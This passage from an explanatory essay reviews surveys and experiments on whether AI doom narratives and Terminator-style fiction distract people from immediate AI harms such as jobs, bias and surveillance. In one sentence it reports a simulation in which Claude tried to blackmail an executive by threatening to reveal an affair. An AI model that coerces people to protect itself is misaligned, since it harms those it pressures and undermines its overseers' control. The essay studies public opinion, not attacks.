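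Even if the effect on fans is real, it doesn't fit well with the claim that these films are a distraction. Scientific American complained that "the Terminator scenario" distracts people from AI weapons, among other things. But in this experiment, the people who had just been thinking about killer robots from films were more worried about AI weapons.

Young and Carpenter conclude that most Americans oppose autonomous weapons because of the weapons themselves. When they asked people to explain their fears, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons. This is some evidence for their conclusion, but people don't always know where their opinions come from. People who read "autonomous weapons" may also have thought of the Terminator anyway, which would explain why the label made no difference.

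Existing worries could instead influence which AI stories people talk about. Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, points out that Hollywood offers many kinds of lethal robot and asks why people talk about the robot uprising in particular. She suspects that it appeals to them because they already worry about machines that decide to kill.

Support for autonomous weapons rises when a survey presents them as necessary, according to a 2016 essay on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Giving people a reason to want the weapons therefore seems to affect their opinions more than using a frightening name for them.

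### Pictures of Skynet

News editors often remind readers of science fiction by illustrating serious warnings about AI with images from films. When diplomats met at the United Nations to discuss autonomous weapons, Reuters illustrated its report with a picture from *The Terminator* and The Wall Street Journal used a still from *RoboCop*, according to Good Authority's *The Skynet Factor*.

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested pictures and warnings separately and together. In March 2020 they surveyed 1,936 American adults, all of whom read a short definition of AI. Some also read a "social progress" sentence saying that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Others read a "Pandora's box" sentence saying that AI "will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a fourth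 read neither.

Each of these groups was split into four by picture: one subgroup saw the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, one saw two friendly-looking household robots, one saw two menacing film AIs, and one saw no picture. The film AIs were Skynet, represented by its logo and a Terminator robot, and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. The four texts and four picture conditions made 16 groups of about 120 people each.

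Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers reversed the scoring for the question about a ban and averaged all three answers into a score from 0 to 4, where 2 meant neither support nor opposition.

The pictures alone made no reliable difference, but the texts made a small one. People who read the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59 and people who read the frightening one averaged 2.41, though neither group differed reliably from people who read no extra sentence, who averaged 2.50. The gap between the hopeful and frightening groups was 0.17 standard deviations. This means that if you picked one person at random from each, the one who had read the hopeful sentence would be more supportive about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the sentences had no effect.

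Text and pictures had more influence together. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw Alexa and Siri with the hopeful sentence, and lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw Skynet and Ultron with the frightening one. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people who know little about AI can't tell what a picture of Skynet is supposed to mean without accompanying text.

Chance could account for much of the 0.48-point gap between these groups. They are the highest and lowest of 16, and if neither texts nor pictures had any effect, chance alone would typically put about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest of 16 groups this size. The two groups also differed in both text and picture, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of Skynet. Across the full experiment, the particular pairing of text and picture explained about 1% of the variation in people's answers. Even the group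 with the most hostile combination was still slightly supportive.

The frightening sentence also mentioned disrupted lives and the end of humanity together. A person who became less supportive of AI after reading it would get the same score whether they were thinking of lost jobs, extinction or both.

### What science fiction viewers think

The same 1,936 people were asked what AI brought to mind before they saw any picture or sentence. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) analysed their answers. About 11% mentioned science fiction, and only 35 people, fewer than 2%, named the Terminator or Skynet. 554 people answered "robots" or something similar, and some of them may have been picturing a film without naming it. Films came up far more often in Yudkowsky's conversations, but he was usually raising the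 subject of AI's future, which may prompt people to mention them.

Science fiction viewers were more likely than others to mention fiction, but they were no more likely to describe AI as dangerous, and their support for it did not differ significantly. When Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of the same people again six months later, how much science fiction people watched did not predict how their support had changed.

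The researchers did find differences among viewers. Among people who followed technology news nearly every day, their model predicted a support score of 2.89 for keen viewers of science fiction and 2.30 for people who rarely watched it. Among keen viewers, however, those who often discussed technology with friends and family had a lower predicted score (1.77) than those who seldom did (2.65).

Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly positive about AI at the time, made menacing films seem exaggerated, while people talked mainly about the menacing films because those are more fun to discuss. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. Together, all the combinations of viewing, news and conversation explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in later attitudes.

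Surveys like this cannot show that films cause an opinion, even when they follow the same people over time. People who enjoy technology may both watch science fiction and support AI, which would hide any fear the films produce, and people who are already anxious may seek out frightening films. "Science fiction" also includes both *WALL-E* and *The Terminator*, so the effects of friendly and hostile machines could cancel out.

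*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a second survey from 2020, in which 1,222 Americans ticked all that applied on a list of things AI might be able to do. About half ticked replacing human jobs, 44% running surveillance on people and 19% taking over the world.

The survey also asked whether entertainment media portray AI realistically. The table compares the 455 people who said yes with the 175 who said no.

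| What AI can do | Found film and TV AI realistic | Found it unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| Run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| Take over the world | 24% | 19% |

This looks like what critics of AI fiction would predict. People who trusted the films were less likely to think of two immediate harms, involving jobs and surveillance, and more likely to think of AI taking over the world. The differences on jobs and surveillance are too large to put down to chance. Nader and colleagues also report a statistically significant difference on taking over the world, but chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five if the two groups held the same view.

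The table has other possible explanations. People who know how companies and governments use AI for surveillance may find films unrealistic because of what they know, in which case their knowledge shaped their view of the films. Among respondents who were either optimistic or pessimistic about AI's future, 83% of those who found the films realistic were optimistic, compared with 64% of those who found them unrealistic. If the first group had learned from Skynet to fear AI, it should have been less optimistic. Many people in that group may have been thinking of friendlier machines, since respondents chose "helpful robots" most often as their image of AI, ahead of "killer robots".

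In the same survey, however, people who said they got information about AI from entertainment were more likely than others to tick jobs and surveillance, and no more likely to tick taking over the world. If films push ordinary harms out of people's minds, these people should have ticked those harms less often. Part of the explanation may be that some people tick more boxes than others in any list.

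Nader and colleagues also ran focus groups with students and staff at their university, and showed them clips from *Terminator 2* and a description of Skynet. The participants still talked more about bias, privacy and surveillance than about doomsday. Only one called a doomsday scenario realistic, and added that it would look nothing like the films. This person expected an AI that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another to destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. Many participants were studying computer science or film, so they probably knew more about AI or fiction than most cinema audiences.

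### Reading about catastrophe

A text about AI can change people's opinions in one sitting if its message is explicit enough. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned Americans with no background in computer science before and after they read three articles. The study mainly tested the effect of anthropomorphic language, which describes machines as if they were people. Critics fear that such language gives the public false ideas about AI.

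Of the 815 participants in the final sample, 718 read neutral explanations of chatbots or of the systems that recommend films and products. Some of these explanations referred to how the systems "think and make the decisions they do", and others referred to the mechanisms behind them. The researchers compared the two versions on 13 measures, including opinions about who is to blame when AI causes harm and whether people could lose control of it. The evidence favoured no difference on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

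The remaining 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of three non-fiction pieces: an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper report of Hinton's warnings, and an account of a simulation in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an executive by threatening to reveal an affair.

These readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of their evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they hadn't, and the data on safety testing were 37 times more likely. A large Bayes factor means that a change very probably happened, but the change may be quite small.

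The result for AI's effect on society is more reliable than the one for safety testing, because people answered the same question before and after reading. The questions about safety testing differed, so some of the apparent change could come from the questions. The researchers also looked only at how the Doomsday readers' answers changed, without comparing them with people who had read something neutral.

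The articles discussed AI systems that seek power and drift away from their intended goals, but the evidence on whether readers became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive. The articles did not make readers less inclined to think that AI would replace human workers, as the data were seven times more likely if opinions had stayed the same than if they had changed. However, readers could become less concerned about job losses without changing their forecasts, and the survey mainly asked whether AI would match doctors and teachers and whether people would prefer it to them.

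Together, the two parts of the experiment suggest that what a text reports about AI matters more than how human it makes AI sound. If the same is true of films, Skynet's attack on humanity would affect viewers more than its self-awareness. Unlike films, though, the Doomsday articles told their audience outright that the dangers were real.

### Nobody left to compare

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, has wondered how the debate about autonomous weapons would have gone if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quotes him in discussing the films' influence. No experiment can answer his question, because adults who have never come across the idea of a killer robot are hard to find. Appel and colleagues could exclude the few students who already knew one of the films they used, but a researcher who did that with *The Terminator* would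 be left with an unrepresentative sample.

This makes a small result hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that decades of films have raised a country's average fear of AI from 4 to 6 on a ten-point scale. A researcher shows half of a sample a picture of Skynet, and fear in that half rises to 6.1. The experiment correctly finds that one more picture adds 0.1, but it doesn't measure the 2 points that the films had already added. The result would be the same if the films had added nothing and people's fear had come from somewhere else.

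Researchers who study other subjects face the same difficulty. One researcher says in an article by the German broadcaster DW, about a film that increased viewers' empathy, that some of the effects seem to last for at least three months. Another points out that viewers always compare a film with their own memories and with other films, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a single film.

Experiments on AI fiction tend to be brief as well. Bingaman and colleagues used a sentence and a few pictures, and measured opinions immediately afterwards. Even first-hand experience with AI may not change opinions much in so short a time. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues had some of their 220 participants talk briefly with a chatbot in April 2023, when many people had never used one. The conversation did not change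 how participants felt about AI more broadly.

Chatbots have become familiar since 2020, and 89% of the participants in the 2026 experiment by Hou and colleagues had used one. Films may now have less influence than they did in 2020, because people can compare the AI in them with chatbots they use.

Longer and more realistic experiments are possible but difficult. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) want psychologists to simulate future technologies and measure how people respond. They suspect that researchers have avoided such work because its results are so open to doubt, and suggest that it may need unusually immersive methods.

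Few of these studies measure the critics' main concern, that science fiction draws attention away from more realistic risks. Overall support for AI can't show this, because it can fall when someone begins to fear rogue machines but still worries about fraud as much as before. To detect displacement, researchers have to ask about at least two dangers, as the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have done with news headlines. An experiment with films could adapt the method of the fault tree study. Half the participants would watch *The Terminator* and half an unrelated thriller, and everyone would then list all the ways they could think of that AI might harm people. If the film draws attention away from other dangers, its viewers should list fraud, surveillance and biased decisions less often than the other group, but if it only adds a danger to those people already have in mind,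 both groups should list those three equally often.

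## What people fear from AI, and whether one fear displaces another

Americans who name their own fears about AI mention job losses far more often than uncontrollable AI. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) sorts the fears of 330 people, who matched the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and political views, into twelve themes. Job losses came up 144 times, irresponsible use by countries or businesses 66 times, misinformation 55 times, AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times, bias 26 times and loss of privacy 17 times.

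Uncontrollable AI accounts for about a tenth of the 493 mentions across the twelve themes. AI gaining consciousness, which sets off the war in the *Terminator* films, accounts for 4%. These people's fears clearly went beyond Skynet. But we can't tell from the list what they would have said if such films didn't exist, and perhaps privacy would then have come up more often. The count also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers, since a fear of government cameras could go under either irresponsible use or privacy.

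Larger polls also find widespread worry about jobs. In March 2026, 70% of Americans polled by Quinnipiac University expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025, according to GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). Only 30% feared for their own jobs, though that was up from 21%.

Loss of control looks much more prominent when pollsters ask about it directly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The poll was released in September, after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

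On these figures, about as many Americans worry about extinction (73%) as expect job losses (70%). But the 330 people who named their own fears mentioned uncontrollable AI only a third as often as jobs. Much of this difference probably comes from how the questions were asked.

### How the question changes the ranking

Quinnipiac's interviewers asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, a comparison of surveys for the research site Our World in Data, takes the answers to mean that 73% believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. But the question measured concern, so the answers don't show how large people think the risk is. Someone who puts the chance at 1% can honestly answer "somewhat concerned", since even a small chance of extinction is alarming.

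Fewer people say yes when asked the more demanding question of whether AI is likely to cause human extinction. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27% said it was. Only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

Voters in the poll who expected AI to wipe out humanity seem to have been about as likely as other voters to treat AI as a priority. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and put AI in their top two. So roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction gave AI priority, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else, and that gap could easily be due to rounding in the published figures. Expecting extinction is therefore unlikely to have pushed many other issues off voters' lists.

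Quinnipiac's September poll also asked which concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Three-quarters said they were concerned about human survival, so many of them must have chosen human misuse. A reporter could therefore use the same poll to write that most Americans fear for humanity's survival or that only a third worry more about autonomous AI than about human misuse.

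The options a survey lists also affect which fears people report. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern as AI improves, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. Electricity isn't among the twelve themes in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*. People may have become more aware of data centres' electricity use between the two studies, but the poll also listed electricity concerns as options. The students who judged the car diagram likewise gave little weight to faults that it didn't list.

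The wording of a survey question can be a problem even when the survey lists the danger. Eileen Yam, a survey researcher interviewed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, avoids the term "algorithmic bias" with the general public. Her surveys often include a "not sure" option, which about a fifth of people choose on some questions. Pollsters have to describe biased decisions in everyday language, and "a computer unfairly refuses you a loan" might worry people more than "AI treats some groups differently".

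Roser's comparison of five American surveys based on random samples suggests that people's overall attitude to AI is more stable than their ranking of its dangers. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, but the proportions varied with the answers people could choose. In 2026, the Pew Research Center let people say that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, while 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. In its March poll, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% expected more good.

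Polls like these show that fear of extinction coexists with fear of losing jobs. To test whether fear of extinction reduces fear of losing jobs, researchers have to change the first and measure the second.

### Three experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, did this with news. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered all three, putting their hypotheses and methods on record in advance.

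In each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, and another about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

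In Study 1, in February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi call this measure "capability", but they came to suspect that it mixed up how likely people thought an outcome was with how serious they thought it would be. In Study 2, in May, they therefore asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons to rate separately, from 1 to 10, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3, in June, they put all three questions to 4,800 Americans, using both the 1-to-5 and 1-to-10 scales for capability.

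The table shows how reading about existential risk changed people's answers. A P value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted P values account for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi registered. There were 69, and if none were true, about three would be expected to pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance.

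| What people rated | Scale | Study | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
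| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential risk seem more plausible, at least on the five-point scale. The rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up a point while the rest did not move. On the ten-point scale, the rise in Study 3 was no longer significant after adjustment, so even this basic effect is modest.

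Six of the seven changes in the ratings of immediate harms were increases, though only the one in Study 1 was clearly larger than chance would produce. If the distraction hypothesis were right, these ratings should have fallen. In Study 3, all the groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing the immediate harms. They expected both kinds of harm to have about equally large effects if they happened.

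The exception is the fall of 0.42 points, on a ten-point scale, in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after adjustment. Hoes and Gilardi ran Study 3 partly to check the earlier results, and in it the same rating rose by 0.11. Calculating back from the P value they report for that rise gives a plausible range for the true effect in Study 3, from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. Study 3 is therefore hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the one in Study 2, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15.

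The two studies' results may have differed because half the participants in Study 2 were British, or because each person in that study rated one randomly chosen statement for each kind of risk, while people in Study 3 rated all of them. The difference may also have been due to chance. If the fall was real, people who had just read about the end of humanity may have compared other harms with it, making a biased hiring program seem less significant. They could do that without thinking biased hiring was any less common, and in the same study they rated immediate harms as more likely, if anything.

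Hoes and Gilardi state their conclusion more cautiously in the text than in the title. They find no consistent evidence that talk of existential risk systematically distracts people from immediate harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. That qualifier seems about right, since the experiments don't rule out distraction in other circumstances.

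The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had believed the distraction argument, welcomed the paper and said he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year before it came out. Others still make the argument. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), published eight months after the experiments, calls the case for existential risk an "ideological distraction" from surveillance and from the concentration of computing power in a few hands. This claim is mostly about who holds power and what politicians do about it, so a survey of individuals couldn't confirm or refute it. No outside team seems to have repeated the experiments, so Study 3 is the best available check on the other two.

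### What the experiments leave open

Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines rather than fiction, and a film could have a stronger or weaker effect. Newspapers present their warnings as fact, often citing a scientist, which should make them more persuasive than *The Terminator*. But five headlines take a minute to read, while a film lasts two hours and viewers may remember it for decades. As with the pictures of Skynet, we can also infer little from a single exposure about the effects that years of exposure have already had.

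People rated each danger separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. A hypothetical person might rate biased decisions at 7 out of 10 both before and after reading the headlines, while their rating for extinction rises from 4 to 8. By Hoes and Gilardi's test, this person hasn't been distracted. But if they have time to write only one letter to their representative, it may now be about extinction. The first two studies also asked people to rank the dangers, which comes closer to such a choice, but the published conclusion is based on the ratings.

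A more basic difficulty is that asking about a danger reminds people of it. A participant who would never have thought of biased decisions may, once asked about them, rate them as highly as anyone else. The experiments therefore provide fairly good evidence that the headlines didn't lower people's concern about immediate harms once people were thinking about those harms, but very little evidence about whether people would have thought of them unprompted.

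Changes in attention may also lead to changes in concern. Leaf Van Boven, a psychologist quoted in a CU Boulder (2020) report on experiments about environmental risks, says that directing attention to such a risk even for a moment can make it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. When people aren't paying attention to the risk, it seems less dangerous and less important to deal with. If the same is true of AI, the questionnaire may have raised concern about bias in every group by mentioning it, which could hide a difference between the groups. A film that only drew attention away from bias could also lower concern about it.

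Hoes and Gilardi's control group read nothing, but in real life people may read about extinction instead of something else. A newspaper reader who gets five articles on extinction instead of five on biased decisions could lose something that a comparison with this control group doesn't measure. Finding out how often newspapers make that substitution would require studying their coverage rather than their readers' minds.

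Hoes and Gilardi also recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up to join studies. Roser excluded surveys of this kind because the people who sign up can differ greatly from everyone else. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. This problem affects the finding that people worry more about immediate harms than about extinction, but it is less serious for the effect of the headlines, because Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned headlines to participants.

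The experiments test only whether warnings about extinction distract people from immediate harms. They don't test the other complaint, that people picture the wrong catastrophe, because a headline about extinction could raise someone's rating of existential risk whether they imagined an armed robot or an AI with only an internet connection. To test that complaint, researchers would have to ask separately about hostile robots and about a system that quietly pursues the wrong goal, then see whether a robot film raises concern about the first and lowers concern about the second. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, people mentioned AI becoming uncontrollable more than twice as often as AI gaining consciousness, which suggests that many of them don't think the danger depends on AI being conscious, though they may still have been imagining robots.

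### A finite pool of worry

The idea that one fear displaces another appears in earlier research on the environment. In 1997, the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so concern about one problem falls as concern about others rises. As Grist (2010) explains it, an immediate threat such as unemployment takes worry away from a more distant one such as global warming.

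One of the studies behind the idea asked farmers in Argentina how much they worried about politics, the weather and climate, and the economy, and then showed them a climate forecast. Greater concern about the climate went with less concern about politics, according to *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025). The paper also describes studies in Britain and the United States that found some decline in concern about climate change during recessions.

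Some of the evidence for a finite pool of worry comes from survey questions that would show one worry displacing another even if people's capacity for worry were unlimited. Grist reports that when unemployment rose in a Californian county, fewer residents chose the environment as the most important policy issue. Residents could name only one issue, so someone who worried about the environment as much as before, but now worried more about losing their job, would stop choosing the environment. A poll that asked people for their greatest fear about AI would have the same problem.

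The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a better test, because a frightening new danger arrived suddenly while researchers were already tracking worry about an old one. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. On three of four measures, people rated climate change just as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for themselves and their families, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% said climate change and 33% said COVID-19.

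On Twitter, however, people in the UK turned to the new subject. Tweets containing the word "climate" made up 0.145% of the tweets Evensen and colleagues collected in the year before March 2020, and 0.064% over the following six months. That share fell by more than half while people's stated concern hardly changed, though the fall could partly reflect a larger number of tweets on other subjects.

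Weber later co-authored a test of the theory, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), which used surveys, tweets and news from the United States, Italy and China to track worry and attention separately. As people worried more about COVID-19 and paid more attention to it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The researchers conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

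*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an earlier presentation of the project, draws on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When attention to COVID-19 rose on Twitter and in the news, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but attention to the economy and unemployment rose. The pandemic was destroying jobs, so people following it had good reason to follow the economy too.

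This makes it hard to predict whether attention to one danger of AI would reduce attention to the others. Deepfakes and rogue superintelligence are quite different problems, so they could compete for attention as the pandemic and terrorism did. But the same companies and often the same products are involved in all of these dangers, so attention to one could instead increase attention to the others, as happened with the pandemic and unemployment. Hoes and Gilardi's results on concern fit what happened to worry in the pandemic, but nobody has yet measured what happened to their participants' attention after the survey.

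Some evidence is consistent with a finite pool of worry. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite a study that found a small fall in concern about climate change in Norway during the pandemic, and another in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian military aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a permanent worry for many people since the recession studies a decade earlier. If so, familiar fears are harder to displace than new ones. Concern about job losses from AI would then be fairly hard to displace, since people have long worried about machines taking work, but concern about a less familiar danger, such as biased software, might be easier to displace.

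Whether one worry displaces another may also depend on which of them grows. Sotis (2023), in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, analysed surveys from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019 with a Lotka–Volterra model, which ecologists use to describe how species compete with or eat one another. Sotis treated worries as the species and estimated whether each one increased or reduced the growth of another. Growing worry about the economy often reduced worry about the environment, but growing worry about the environment often increased worry about the economy.

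Sotis proposes a pyramid of worries, with economic concerns at the bottom and environmental ones at the top, where other worries tend to reduce them. If fears about AI behaved in the same way, fear for jobs would be near the bottom and fear of extinction near the top, so worrying about jobs would distract people from extinction. *Nature*'s editors feared the opposite. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that people with a finite pool of worry wouldn't necessarily focus on the most dramatic danger. In Grist's explanation, too, the immediate threat displaces the distant one.

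### Fears that grow together

The main alternative to the finite-pool-of-worry hypothesis is the affect-generalization hypothesis. As Ekinci and Van Lange describe it, worry about one issue can spread to others and make people more worried in general. In the 2020 analysis by Sisco and colleagues, people whose worry about COVID-19 increased also tended to become more worried about climate change. According to the published paper, people's sense that the two problems were related doesn't fully explain this.

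There is reason to expect fears about AI to reinforce each other too. Someone who learns that a chatbot's makers can't reliably control it has reason to worry about extinction, but also about trusting the chatbot with medical advice or a loan application. Hoes and Gilardi's first study fits this explanation, since readers of headlines about extinction rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms and 0.28 points more capable of causing existential ones. In Study 3, the increase for immediate harms was smaller and could have been due to chance, so the experiments offer only tentative support for this idea.

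Changes in opinion over time also look more like fears reinforcing each other than one displacing another. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity in 2023, and that the figure has since risen to 61%. Among conservatives it barely moved, from 45% to 44%. A Pew report from September 2026, which Roser uses, says that Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its effect on jobs. If fear of extinction were displacing other fears, liberals should have become less worried about jobs.

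The two fears could have grown together without either causing the other. Liberals may have come to dislike technology companies or the politicians allied with them, and then become more willing to believe anything bad about AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A person who distrusts those leaders has grounds to fear both that they will replace workers and that they will lose control of what they build. A displacement effect could also exist but be too small to notice while opinion of AI is worsening overall.

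People who see AI worries as complementary often add that the dangers share remedies. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Such standards could cover both a model that discriminates and one that evades its operators, so a voter who wants them needn't decide which danger matters more. The argument is weaker for remedies that address only one problem. Retraining displaced workers, for example, does nothing about a rogue superintelligence, and banning AI systems that copy themselves doesn't help people denied loans by an algorithm.

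Committed campaigners may also differ from survey respondents. Someone who has spent years arguing about extinction, or about biased software, has reasons that the general public lacks to see the other cause as a competitor.

If fears about AI do rise together, they may also fall together. A viewer who finds Skynet ridiculous might become less worried about extinction and, as that feeling spreads, about surveillance or fraud. That would hurt both camps' causes, though neither fear would have displaced the other.

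## Attention in the press, in government and in funding

Talk of extinction could push immediate harms off the agendas of newspapers, legislatures and foundations, even if it doesn't make anyone less concerned about those harms.

### Limited room for news

*Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) argued that attention to public issues is zero-sum, so one issue can gain attention only if others lose it. At the time, the evening news on an American network lasted about 22 minutes excluding advertisements, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and the *New York Times* usually put seven or eight on its front page. Politicians often preferred to deal with one problem at a time and had to set priorities when they divided the budget. Cable channels and newsletters had increased the amount of news, but Zhu saw little evidence that they had increased the number of issues covered.

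Zhu's mathematical model describes how news coverage moves people from one concern to another. Let P be the percentage of people who name the federal budget deficit as the country's most important problem, and Q the percentage who name a war. Let M and N be the numbers of recent news stories about the deficit and the war. Then:

change in P = (b × M × Q) − (c × N × P)

The first term is the share of people who switch from the war to the deficit because of news about the deficit, and the second is the share who switch the other way because of news about the war. The constants b and c measure how strongly each story affects people. In an invented example, 30% of people name the deficit and 20% the war, there are 10 stories about the deficit and 40 about the war, and b and c are both 0.01. The deficit gains 2 percentage points and loses 12, so it falls to 20% and the war rises to 30%.

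Zhu tested the model on 48 weeks of news and polls from June 1990 to April 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, a dispute over the deficit and a recession. The war and the deficit competed for public attention. News about the war drew attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as fighting approached, and news about the deficit drew attention away from the war around the government shutdown of October 1990. But news about either one increased concern about the recession. Zhu attributed this to reporters, who often speculated about damage to the economy when covering the deficit and the war.

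The polls recorded which issue people called the most important problem, so one issue could gain only if others lost, as in the Californian figures on unemployment and the environment. Zhu replied to this criticism that people name no more than four or five issues on average, even when a survey lets them name as many as they like. That suggests a limit, but a person could still name two dangers from AI among those four or five.

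Later research has mostly supported the idea that issues compete. *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) analysed Gallup polls on the most important problem from 1958 to 2020 and found that issues mainly competed for the American public's attention, with no change over time in the balance between competition and cooperation. *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (CCR, 2022), an article from the Hong Kong research centre that Zhu directed, reports that two studies from the 2010s extended the theory to social media. The first found competition there too, and the second added cooperation.

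The limit on space applies to all news together, so an extra article about extinction could replace one about taxes or football instead of one about biased software. Two dangers from the same technology may or may not compete for coverage, and studies of other related subjects have found different results. Zhu cites a study in which coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases either had no effect on coverage of the others or increased it. After the *Sewol* ferry disaster in South Korea in 2014, however, attention to the government and attention to the ferry's owner displaced each other in online news and on Twitter. This may be because people were choosing whether to blame the government or the owner, while nobody has to choose between AIDS and cancer. Stories about AI's dangers might similarly compete when journalists ask which danger is the greatest, but reinforce one another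 when journalists ask whether AI companies can be trusted.

### How talk of extinction might distract institutions

*Nature*'s editors and other critics have suggested several ways in which talk of extinction could distract institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) combines these into one argument. The first premise is that the talk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to focus on AI that doesn't exist yet. The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

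Swoboda and colleagues, most of whom are philosophers, find the argument largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer.

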